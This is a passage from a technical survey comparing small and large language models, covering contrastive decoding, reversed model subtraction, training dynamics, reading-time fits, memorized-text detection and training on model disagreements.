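The noisy picture kept most of the information about objects, so subtracting its predictions gave little useful signal, whereas a model with 1.5 billion parameters lacks much of what a 65-billion-parameter model has learned. The vision results therefore can't show that subtracting a small model is useless, and the GSM8K improvement over greedy decoding is evidence that it isn't. The random noise that did so well for LLaVA still fell slightly short of greedy decoding (51.4% against 50.0%).

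The criticism applies more directly to the withheld prompt in the 2022 method, which is itself a damaged input.

It also applies when the two sides of a comparison sample differently. Chang and colleagues' tests on factual text used a lower nucleus threshold for the subtracted scores than for the experts alone, which could account for some of the improvement in accuracy. Equal thresholds wouldn't have been perfectly fair either, because subtraction also changes the shape of the distribution. Separate comparisons with greedy decoding and with the constraint alone would be more informative.

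A small amateur could also cause a general push towards one answer, if it overuses some answer. This would be easiest to see on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but the scores there show no sign of it: LLaMA-65B scored 84.2 alone and 84.3 with contrastive decoding. The effect is harder to judge on multiple-choice tests where a small model prefers a certain style of wrong answer, as may be the case with HellaSwag.

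Measuring Chen and colleagues' margin could settle some of these doubts, because it requires only the two models' logits for a right answer and a wrong one. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a large and a small language model. On GSM8K, it would show how often the small model scores the right next step above a wrong one, before the constraint, sampling or voting affects the result.

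## Text that small models find likelier than large ones do

Reversing the subtraction in contrastive decoding finds text that a small model rates as more likely than a large one does. Such text has little practical use but may show what changes as models grow. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) generated it for this purpose in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, a study of six OPT models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and the researchers had saved copies of each from many points in training.

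Larger models still predict human writing better than smaller ones in newer model families. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports a perplexity per word of 9.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model in the openly documented OLMo 2 family and 8.76 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Xia and colleagues wanted to find text that smaller models predict better than larger ones.

### Two failed attempts

Researchers first tried to construct such text without a model. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in subtitles with random ones, expecting larger models to assign the result a lower probability than smaller ones would. Perplexity still fell as model size increased, even when every token was random.

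Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the pattern of their context, even when the context is noise. The noise must have had some pattern, though, because the OPT models' average perplexity was far below the size of the vocabulary. No model can achieve that if every token is equally likely to come next. Some tokens probably appeared more often than others, and the larger models picked this up faster.

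The other attempt used wrong answers from 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Larger models also gave the wrong answers higher probability, probably because a wrong answer still fits the question. In one question, yesterday was April 30, 2021, and the model must give today's date. All the wrong options are dates in 2021 in the requested format. A larger model can be better both at predicting the format and at choosing the right date. On tasks where accuracy improved gradually, the perplexities of right and wrong answers fell together for most of training and separated only near the end.

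### Subtracting probabilities instead of log-probabilities

Xia and colleagues then used two models to generate the text. They gave the next-token probabilities of OPT-125M a weight of +1 and those of OPT-30B a weight of −1:

p′(x) = p_small(x) − p_large(x)

The program drops every token with a negative result and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. It then chooses a token by greedy decoding or nucleus sampling. Each text began with the first five tokens of a real document and continued for 50 more.

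This method subtracts one model's probability from the other's, whereas contrastive decoding uses their ratio. The table shows the effect with invented probabilities for the token after "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that".

| Token | Small model | Large model | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
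| good | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Net-Message | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 |

If the models agree on all other tokens, subtracting probabilities leaves "great" with a probability of about 0.67 and "good" with 0.33. Subtracting log-probabilities would choose "Net-Message" unless a plausibility constraint removed it. Subtracting probabilities needs no such constraint, because the difference can never exceed the small model's probability, so a very rare token will almost never be chosen by accident.

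Both models rank "bad" first, but the subtraction removes it. The output consists of tokens that are likelier under the small model than under the large one, whether or not they are the small model's top choices, so it is not typical of the small model.

The same rule also works in the usual direction. When Xia and colleagues subtracted OPT-125M from OPT-1.3B, the MAUVE score rose from 0.16 to 0.85 with greedy decoding, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 with nucleus sampling.

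### Perplexity that rises with size

The method keeps only tokens to which OPT-125M gives a higher probability than OPT-30B does, so OPT-125M is guaranteed to have lower perplexity on the generated text. Scores from other models are therefore a better test. Perplexity rose with size across the OPT family, including the 1.3-, 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which weren't used to generate the text. GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on a different dataset, showed a similar trend. Passages of 100 and 500 tokens did too, although their quality was worse.

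Text from OPT-125M alone showed only a modest rise, and text from OPT-30B showed the usual fall with or without the subtraction. The reversed subtraction therefore seems to detect something that changes systematically with model size, not just quirks of the two models.

The comparison with other sizes matters because any two models give different probabilities to some text, so finding text that is likelier under a small model than a large one is not by itself evidence about scale. In *Model-diff*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random tokens and altered them until one model gave the text a fairly high probability, then scored the result with a second model. About 98% of the texts found with GPT-2 Small were likelier under that model than under GPT-2 Medium, and 99% of those found with GPT-2 Medium were likelier under GPT-2 Medium. The figures were also about 99% in both directions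 for the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2, which are the same size.

A model's size affects its predictions more than its random starting point does. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated how far Pythia models' predictions diverge on 10,000 passages. Copies of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point diverged by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Models of different sizes diverged by 0.15 to 1.7 bits, so the smallest gap between sizes was only slightly larger than the gap between copies.

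### What the text is like

Greedy decoding with the reversed subtraction continues the prompt "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", which clashes with "Fortunately". The narrator then wakes a sleeping husband and discovers that the narrator is also still asleep. Another prompt mentions Lisbeth Salander, the heroine of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. The continuation describes a blonde woman who lives in Britain with her husband Matt and their daughter Lizz, and then describes Lizz and Matt as a couple who "have been dating for a while". OPT-30B names the film under greedy decoding, both by itself and with OPT-125M subtracted.

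Xia and colleagues describe the small model's text as grammatical and meaningful, but odd or out of touch with the real world. They infer that small models are already "highly capable linguistically" and that scale mainly adds other kinds of knowledge.

The paper's examples only partly support this. The greedy continuations are mostly grammatical, but the sampled ones contain errors such as "I was able fix my old" and one passage that breaks down completely. False statements also appear on the large model's side. Text generated with OPT-30B minus OPT-125M credits *The Brain: The Story of You* to Michael Gazzaniga and David Eagleman, but Eagleman wrote it alone. The paper prints examples for three prompts and does not count grammatical or factual errors in either kind of text.

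The examples also lack the loops that contrastive decoding was designed to prevent, whichever model is subtracted from the other. Without subtraction, both models loop. OPT-125M repeats a sentence about "a long day of work", and OPT-30B repeats one about family and friends. Looping therefore does not distinguish the small model from the large one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the larger model predicts even repetitive text slightly better.

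### How the preference develops during training

Xia and colleagues also scored the text with checkpoints saved during each model's training. As training went on, the text became more likely under OPT-125M and less likely under the larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model showed both trends, with perplexity falling at first and then rising. They conclude that all the models initially learn to predict such text better, and that the larger ones later assign it less probability while the smallest does not.

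The initial improvement is expected because an untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so its perplexity on any readable text starts near the size of the vocabulary and has to fall. The researchers could have missed this early fall in the larger models, because the earliest saved copy of OPT-30B had already processed 8 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for OPT-125M. The later rise is more informative because it means further training made the larger models give this text less probability.

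Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) offer a possible reason in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analyzed about 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared each model's word probabilities with simple counts from its training text. The predictions first resembled the overall frequency of words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. This happened at every size, but larger models moved further from the statistics of short sequences.

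A model that relies more on short sequences would give more probability to text whose phrases are familiar but don't fit together. "All that great" and "dating for a while" are both common phrases, and a reader sees the errors only by comparing these phrases with "Fortunately" or with the family relationships in the previous sentence. Michaelov and colleagues did not test the generated OPT text, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

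### The order in which models learn tokens

Xia and colleagues followed 102,350 tokens from 50 books through training to see whether models of all sizes learn the same things. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity over time and classified the trend as flat, falling or rising. About 60% of tokens matched one of these descriptions.

Tokens whose perplexity was flat in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training were also flat in larger models, but those that were flat in the 175-billion-parameter model were often still improving in smaller ones. The researchers treat a flat token as one the model has finished learning, so a large model has learned roughly all the tokens a small one has, along with others. Most flat tokens were prepositions, determiners such as "the", punctuation and the later parts of split words.

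Some tokens became harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict as training continued. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues looked at parts of speech and positions in the text but could not find what the tokens had in common.

A flat trend in loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned the token. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while training a 1-billion-parameter model further on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens and high for 11%, probably because the context doesn't determine what those 11% will be. Loss can also be flat before a model starts to learn a token. Wang and colleagues, who described token losses as S-shaped curves, found that on an artificial task most tokens stayed near the same high loss until the model learned them, at different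 times. The criterion in the OPT study checks only the trend, so its flat tokens may include some that no model can predict.

The broader claim, that different models learn in a similar order, has held up better. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. It recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. Copying came first, followed by simple text operations and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. The agreement disappeared when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

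### Models with equal perplexity

If all models follow the same path, a large model stopped early should behave like a small one that has finished training. Xia and colleagues found this largely true. Whatever their size, models with the same perplexity on held-out text had similar perplexities on each group of tokens and similar average accuracy on the 74 BIG-Bench tasks.

Later work supports this rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on different amounts of text, and those with equal loss scored about equally on 12 tasks. However, all the models scored near chance on four of the tasks, so those four provide little evidence about the rule. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports similarly close scores on BLiMP, a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.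 Pythia-70M scored 72.0% after 8.4 billion tokens, with a loss of 4.73, and Pythia-160M scored 71.6% after 4.2 billion tokens, with a loss of 4.71.

The rule fails for text generated by the reversed subtraction. OPT models with equal perplexity on ordinary text had different perplexities on this text and on text generated by OPT-30B minus OPT-125M. An early checkpoint of a large model therefore differs somewhat from a fully trained small model, even though O'Brien and Lewis found that a partly trained model could replace a small amateur model.

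Size may not be the only reason for the difference. OPT-125M trained for 600,000 updates of half a million tokens each, while OPT-30B trained for 75,000 updates of 4 million tokens each. They therefore reached the same perplexity after different numbers of updates, and their learning rates also differed.

### Does scale mainly add knowledge?

The inference that small models have already learned the grammar depends on the generated text being grammatical, which greedy decoding makes likely. Greedy decoding chooses the token with the largest difference in probability, and the small model must assign that token a fairly high probability. If the small model wrongly spreads a little probability over hundreds of ungrammatical tokens, none of them has a large enough difference to be chosen. Nucleus sampling can choose some of them, and the clearest errors appear in the sampled examples.

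Direct tests suggest that models learn much of grammar early. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), models of five sizes barely improved on most kinds of Chinese grammar during the first 100 million tokens. They then improved quickly and began to level off at about 1 billion tokens, whereas OPT-125M processed 300 billion in training.

But some grammatical rules remain difficult. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained an OPT model on only 100 million words. In 24 of BLiMP's 67 categories, it gave the ungrammatical sentences lower average perplexity than the grammatical ones, and the mistake usually appeared early in training and persisted. In one of these categories, a verb must agree with a distant subject when a closer noun suggests the wrong form, so relying on short sequences would cause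 errors. The failures may reflect the small amount of text more than the size of the model, and Manna and colleagues note that some of the test sentences are strange or ambiguous. However, Pythia-70M scored only 73.9% on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%, even after training on far more text (16.8 billion tokens).

The difference between what small and large models learn may depend more on how often something appears in the training text than on whether it is grammar or knowledge. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, mixing in examples of two invented tasks at controlled rates. The smaller models learned the tasks only when the examples were common, while the larger ones also learned them when they were rare. In a simplified experiment, a small model learned a little from each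 rare example, but updates from common tasks erased it before the next rare example arrived. Larger models retained more. The rules for common sentences appear constantly in ordinary text, whereas most individual facts appear rarely, so a small model would learn most of the grammar and few of the facts even if grammar were no easier to learn.

This account also predicts that small models know common facts, and they do. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Pythia models with 1.4 billion or more parameters recalled at least 85% of the national capitals and official languages tested, but models of up to 2.8 billion could not recall who wrote any of the books tested. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall keeps improving well beyond the model sizes in the OPT study, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size across 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

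No published study appears to have repeated the reversed subtraction with a newer model family. Such a study would test the 2022 inference more directly if it used longer prompts and had readers mark grammatical and factual errors separately. A 50-token continuation of a five-token prompt contains few facts to check and has little context to contradict.

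## Where small and large models disagree on existing text

Researchers can also give a small model and a large one the same finished text and compare their predictions token by token. This comparison involves no search, sampler or plausibility constraint, so it shows more directly the differences that contrastive decoding exploits. These differences have helped researchers find memorized passages, explain reading times and train better models.

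### Two measures of disagreement

The simpler measure, called the gap, is the large model's log-probability for the actual next token in the text minus the small model's.

The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the two models' whole distributions:

KL = Σ p_large(x) · [log p_large(x) − log p_small(x)]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It gives the average gap if the next token were drawn from the large model's distribution.

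Suppose only two tokens can follow "The unicorns lived in a remote". The large model gives "valley" 0.9 and "village" 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the text continues with "valley", the gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. If it continues with "village", the gap is log 0.25, or −1.39. The KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.23, whichever token comes next. It is never negative, and swapping the models changes it to 0.31.

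The KL divergence doesn't show which model predicts better. If "valley" follows in 90% of such contexts, the large model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen, and the average gap is also 0.23. If "valley" follows in only 60% of them, the small model predicts better and the average gap is −0.31, but the KL divergence is still 0.23. An average gap well below the average KL divergence is therefore a sign that the large model is overconfident.

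A cruder measure checks only whether the two models rank the same token first. By that measure, the models in the example agree.

### Memorized text

Carlini and colleagues compared a large and a small model before contrastive decoding was introduced. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), they used the comparison to find passages that GPT-2 XL had copied from its training data. They generated 200,000 passages with each of three sampling methods and ranked each set in six ways. For every ranking, they inspected 100 of the top 1,000 passages, searched the web for exact matches, and had OpenAI check them against the training data.

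Ranking passages by lowest perplexity worked badly because many of the top passages were loops such as "I love you. I love you", or trivial sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100. A small model also predicts these well, so Carlini and colleagues looked for passages that only the large model predicted unexpectedly well. They divided the log of GPT-2 XL's perplexity by the log of the smaller model's. With invented numbers, a loop might have a log perplexity of 0.4 under the large model and 0.5 under the small one, a ratio of 0.8. A serial number that only the large model has memorized might have log perplexities of 0.5 and 4.0, a ratio of 0.125.

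The table shows how many of the 100 inspected passages contained memorized text.

| Ranking | Sampled from an empty prompt | Sampled with a high starting temperature | Sampled from web-page openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The smallest model was the better comparison, just as it was the better amateur in contrastive decoding. But zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, beat both models on all three sets, so judging by the count alone, a second neural network was unnecessary. Zlib can detect repetition because repetitive text compresses well.

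However, the small model found rarer material. Its top passages included 13 strings of essentially random characters, such as identifiers and encoded data, compared with one for zlib. Zlib mostly found headlines, licenses and other text that appears in many places.

Another experiment shows how model size affects memorization. One document in the training data contained many Reddit addresses, each repeated a different number of times. GPT-2 XL reproduced every tested address that occurred at least 33 times, GPT-2 Medium about half of them and GPT-2 Small none. When given the first six characters of an address's random code, GPT-2 Small reproduced only the address that occurred 359 times.

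Later work found the signal much weaker on ordinary passages. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested several methods for detecting whether a passage was in a model's training data. It scored each method by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. Comparing the model with a second one worked best overall, but most of the second models worked poorly, and combining them didn't help.

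The two studies are compatible. Carlini's team inspected the very top of a ranking, where even a weak signal can pick out blatant copies. The later study tested typical passages, and its tests worked better when models had trained on the same data more times. A model that has trained on a passage only once may have memorized little of it.

The 2024 study also recommends a comparison model trained on similar text that mostly doesn't overlap with the target model's training data. A smaller model from the same family doesn't qualify because it learned from the same documents, so the gap between the two mixes memorization with everything else the larger model does better. Stronger tests hold the size fixed and vary the data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes methods that train tens or hundreds of comparison models on different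 subsets, and warns that using only one lowers precision. For fine-tuned models, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the same model before fine-tuning, so the difference reflects only what the new data changed.

### Words that large models predict too well

Psychologists and linguists also compare language models by how well they predict human reading times. They use a word's surprisal, the negative of its log-probability, because people tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, found that surprisal from larger models predicted reading times less well, even though those models were better at predicting words.

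Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from about 125 million to 66 billion parameters. One dataset recorded how quickly 181 people read ten stories word by word, and the other recorded the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. They first used a statistical model to predict the reading times from simple features such as word length, then added each language model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved. In every family, surprisal from the smallest model improved the predictions most, and the improvement shrank as models grew.

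The largest discrepancies came from names, other nouns and adjectives. For most of these groups, average surprisal was more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest, so the largest gave the words over four times as much probability. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, but people still slow down at names. The large models' surprisal therefore predicted reading times that were too short.

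Errors in a downstream task, such as predicting reading times, can occur where small and large models barely disagree. For words such as "could" and "might", surprisal differed by less than 1 bit across model sizes, but the reading times predicted from the largest models' surprisal were too long. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the statistical method, which multiplies surprisal by a number chosen to match the reading times. Large models have lower surprisal overall, so this number is larger for them, and the predictions are too long for words whose surprisal hasn't fallen with model size.

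Researchers suspected that larger models fit reading times worse because they had memorized word sequences from their training data. If those data included the test stories, we could learn little about reading from the result. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, checked this by training three new models on about 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five datasets. Deliberately training the models on the test passages made the effect stronger, so leaked text can exaggerate the effect but isn't needed to produce it. They conclude that larger models learn more complex associations between words instead of relying on exact copies. Their largest model had only 162 million parameters, so memorization could still play a bigger role in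 models hundreds of times that size.

More training also produces the effect, even when model size stays the same. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then get worse. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation. The Pythia models' predictions most resemble counts of word pairs and triples at about the same point in training. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, counts of single words and word pairs correlated better with reading times than counts of longer sequences.

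They argue that readers have too little time to combine the previous word fully with everything before it. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, and the eyes need part of that time to prepare for the next movement. Fast reading would then depend on shallow predictions, which a small or partly trained model approximates better. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, still gives large models' superhuman accuracy on rare words as a leading explanation.

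In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues challenge the idea that large models have become less like human readers. Earlier studies had used only the final layer's predictions. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 models, applying each model's final scoring step to its inner layers, much as the decoding method DoLa does. For word-by-word reading of the ten stories, the average improvement in fit was 23.6 on the paper's scale for the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 for the last fifth. At their best layers, larger models generally did at least as well as small ones.

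Larger models have an advantage in any search for the best layer because they have more layers to choose from (these had between 6 and 64). That can't be the whole explanation, because in many of the billion-parameter models around 80% of the inner layers beat the best final layer in the family. The improvement was greatest for long and infrequent words, which large models had predicted too well.

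There are exceptions. In the Maze task, where people choose between two possible next words, later layers fitted best, but larger models did worse on the ten stories whichever layer the researchers used. A test in 13 languages gave mixed results. Several studies found that larger models fit brain activity better, while *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite for brain scans.

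### Where solutions diverge

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and one different token can change the reasoning that follows. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, measured how often this happens with two DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The large model wrote 7.6 million tokens of solutions. The researchers then ran the small model on the same text and compared the two models' top choices at each position.

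Many differences are only in wording, such as "let us" for "let's". To separate these from real disagreements, Fu and colleagues inserted the small model's token and had the large model finish the sentence. They then used a third model, with 72 billion parameters, to judge whether the new sentence changed the meaning, logic or conclusion, and called the token divergent if it did.

| Type of problem | Top choices differ | Divergent tokens |
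|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The models therefore agree at about nine positions in ten, and more than half of their differences are harmless. The small model would change the argument at only 2.8% of positions, but the large model's answers to AIME competition problems averaged about 15,000 tokens. At that rate, an answer of that length would contain more than 400 such changes.

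To test whether these tokens matter, Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict them and to call the large model only when it predicted one. On AIME problems, the small model alone scored 12% and the large one 57%. The combination scored 55%, with the large model supplying about 12% of the tokens. When they trained the network to call the large model for every difference, including harmless ones, the score was only 40%, although the large model supplied slightly more of the tokens. This is good evidence that the divergent tokens account for most of the gap in accuracy, and that checking whether the models' top choices differ is a poor way to identify them.

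The small model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, was on average 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere, and rare tokens were more likely to diverge. The network also called the large model more often at the start and end of each line of thought, where an approach is chosen or abandoned.

These percentages probably understate the disagreement between most pairs of models. Both DeepSeek models were trained on solutions from the same larger model, which makes their wording similar. The judge was also given only one sentence, so it would miss a choice whose effects appeared later.

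Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared whole solutions instead of tokens. They used two pairs of models, Qwen3 with 32 and 8 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 and 20 billion, on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The larger models led by 6.4 and 7.4 points on average. To find problems where this advantage was reliable, Lin and Huang ran each model ten times on every problem and kept the problems that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one. If both models had a 50% chance of solving a problem, a gap this large in the larger model's favor would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the filter removes most chance differences.

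It left 115 problems for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, read pairs of solutions and described what the larger model had done better. A clustering program sorted nearly 3,800 descriptions into six groups for each pair of models, and another language model named the groups.

The most common theme was what Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger model works out which conditions an answer must satisfy, restates the problem in those terms and uses them to rule out possibilities. The smaller one more often tries values and follows surface cues. On this account, the small model's crucial failure comes early, when it chooses how to set up the problem. In programming, by contrast, larger models were mainly better at tracking how variables change and producing output in the exact format required.

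The theme is less certain than the gaps in accuracy because of how it was identified. Gemini was told that one solution was correct and the other wrong, and was asked why the correct one succeeded, so it may have described how good solutions differ from bad ones in general. Comparing a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model would show how much of the pattern depends on size.

### Knowledge, memorization, calibration and noise

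A large gap on a token can have several causes. For example, the large model may know a fact, or it may have memorized the passage. Rewording the passage should help distinguish these, since a model that knows where Obama was born should still predict "Honolulu" in a new sentence, whereas a memorized serial number can't be reworded. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple version of this, comparing GPT-2 XL's perplexity on a passage before and after lowercasing it. They found 53 memorized passages among 100 sampled from an empty prompt, more than they found by comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small, but the method mainly picked out text with unusual capitalization.

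Differences in calibration can produce a gap even when the two models have learned the same thing. Suppose the large model gives "valley" a probability of 0.9 and "village" 0.1, and the small one gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the small model's logits by a temperature of 0.5 turns its probabilities into exactly 0.9 and 0.1, so the models differ only in confidence. With only two tokens, some temperature will remove the gap at any one position where the models rank them in the same order, so a more useful test is whether a single temperature removes most of the gaps across a long text. If it does, the gaps are poor evidence that the large model knows more, although its probabilities may still be more accurate.

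The remaining cause of disagreement is noise. Kishino and colleagues found that copies of a Pythia model that differ only in their random starting point disagree almost as much as the closest pair of sizes does. When two models are close in size, much of the gap between them could therefore be due to chance. A second copy of the small model, trained from a different starting point, would show how much, but developers seldom release one.

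These causes also affect contrastive decoding differently. The method depends on gaps in knowledge between the two models. But a memorized passage would get an equally high contrast, so in principle the subtraction could make a model more likely to reproduce its training data. No published study appears to have measured how much each of the four causes contributes to the gaps between a large and a small model.

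### Training on the disagreements

*LightReasoner* (2025) tests whether the gaps are useful by training the stronger model on them. The experts were five Qwen2.5 mathematics models and variants with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the amateur was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the solutions the paper examines, the KL divergence between expert and amateur was below 0.1 for 60% of tokens and above 0.4 for 20%. It averaged 1.99 where the models' top choices differed and 0.17 where they agreed. But it exceeded 0.4 at a tenth of the positions where they agreed, so comparing only top choices would miss these gaps.

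The method has two stages. The expert first writes the opening 128 tokens of its solutions to school mathematics problems, and the program keeps every position where the KL divergence exceeds 0.4. At each one, it applies the plausibility constraint with α = 0.2 and gives the remaining tokens a target probability:

target(x) ∝ p_expert(x) / p_amateur(x)

This is contrastive decoding's original score turned into probabilities. The expert then trains on these targets, without using any correct answers.

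The table gives average scores on seven tests. The middle column shows the usual alternative, in which the model trains on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Expert | Before training | Own correct solutions | LightReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.4 | 50.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
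| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

The base models gained a lot, and the 1.5-billion-parameter base model needed half an hour of computation instead of four hours. The two instruction-tuned models gained almost nothing. As with contrastive decoding itself, the benefit was largest for models that had received little further training.

Control experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separate the choice of positions from the contrast. The last column averages six tests.

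| Training | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 34.2 | 68.8 | 41.2 |
| Selected positions, with contrast | 70.6 | 59.3 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| All positions, with contrast | 67.6 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected positions, without contrast | 62.0 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 44.8 |
| All positions, without contrast | 55.5 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 42.6 |

The contrast added 9.2 points to the average. With it in place, selecting positions by KL divergence hardly changed the average (54.0 against 53.8), which gives little support to the paper's view that the selected positions are critical moments of reasoning.

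Even so, training the model on its own predictions, without contrasting them with an amateur's, produced most of the gain on GSM8K, raising the score from 42.5 to 62.0. A model can't learn much new mathematics from its own predictions without feedback on which are correct, so the base model could probably solve many of these problems already but failed to give a usable answer. Adding the contrast raised the GSM8K score by another 8.6 points. On SVAMP, training without the contrast lowered the score by 12 points, and adding the contrast more than reversed the loss.

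Another set of controls replaced the amateur. A general-purpose amateur the same size as the 1.5-billion-parameter expert raised the average on five tests from 52.7 to 64.1, while the smaller amateur raised it to 68.1. A difference in mathematical training was therefore enough to produce a gain without a difference in size. An amateur better at mathematics than the expert gave almost no gain (53.2). Using the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model as the amateur for the 7-billion-parameter expert reduced the average from 63.9 to 60.9, although the smaller model scored well below the expert on GSM8K.

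### Training on contrastively decoded text

A model can also learn from a contrast indirectly, by training on contrastively decoded text. In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, training on such text raised average scores more than training on plain samples did, but the gain was uneven across individual tests. The last column of the table uses the best amateur, an early checkpoint of the expert.

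| Test | Original text only | With plain samples | With contrastively decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 24.46 | 23.56 | 23.73 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 71.03 | 72.09 | 71.72 |
| Knowledge of the physical and social world | 53.18 | 53.17 | 53.80 |
| Forming new words | 66.90 | 64.67 | 70.55 |

Plain samples were slightly but reliably better for grammar and for predicting ordinary text, while contrastively decoded text was better for world knowledge, word formation and keeping track of objects in a story. We would expect this division if an early checkpoint has already learned much of the grammar, because the subtraction then gives less weight to what the two models share. Plain samples also resemble the original text more closely, which should help a model predict more text of the same kind.

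The differences are small, except in word formation and object tracking. The ten repetitions make chance a less likely explanation, but the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint separately for every test. The scores therefore show the best result from each kind of text on each test, and a single model may not have achieved them all.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a related contrast to clean training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on hate speech, then subtracted its scores from those of another Qwen2.5 model as that model rewrote the same collection in inoffensive language. Ordinary contrastive decoding often produced incoherent rewrites, so they penalized only the tokens that the fine-tuned model favored most strongly. Training GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic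 from 42% to 18%.

The subtracted model is small, but it is useful because of the hate speech it learned, and in some cases the rewriting model was no larger. The cleaning process also included an instruction to remove offensive content and a program that chose the best of several rewrites, so subtraction accounts for only part of the improvement.

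## Adding a small model's differences to a large model

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's scores because the small model is worse than the large one. But a small model fine-tuned for a task can be better at that task than a large model that wasn't. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters also takes much less compute than fine-tuning one with 70 billion. Several methods therefore measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's scores and add the difference to a large model's scores.

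### Steering with two small models

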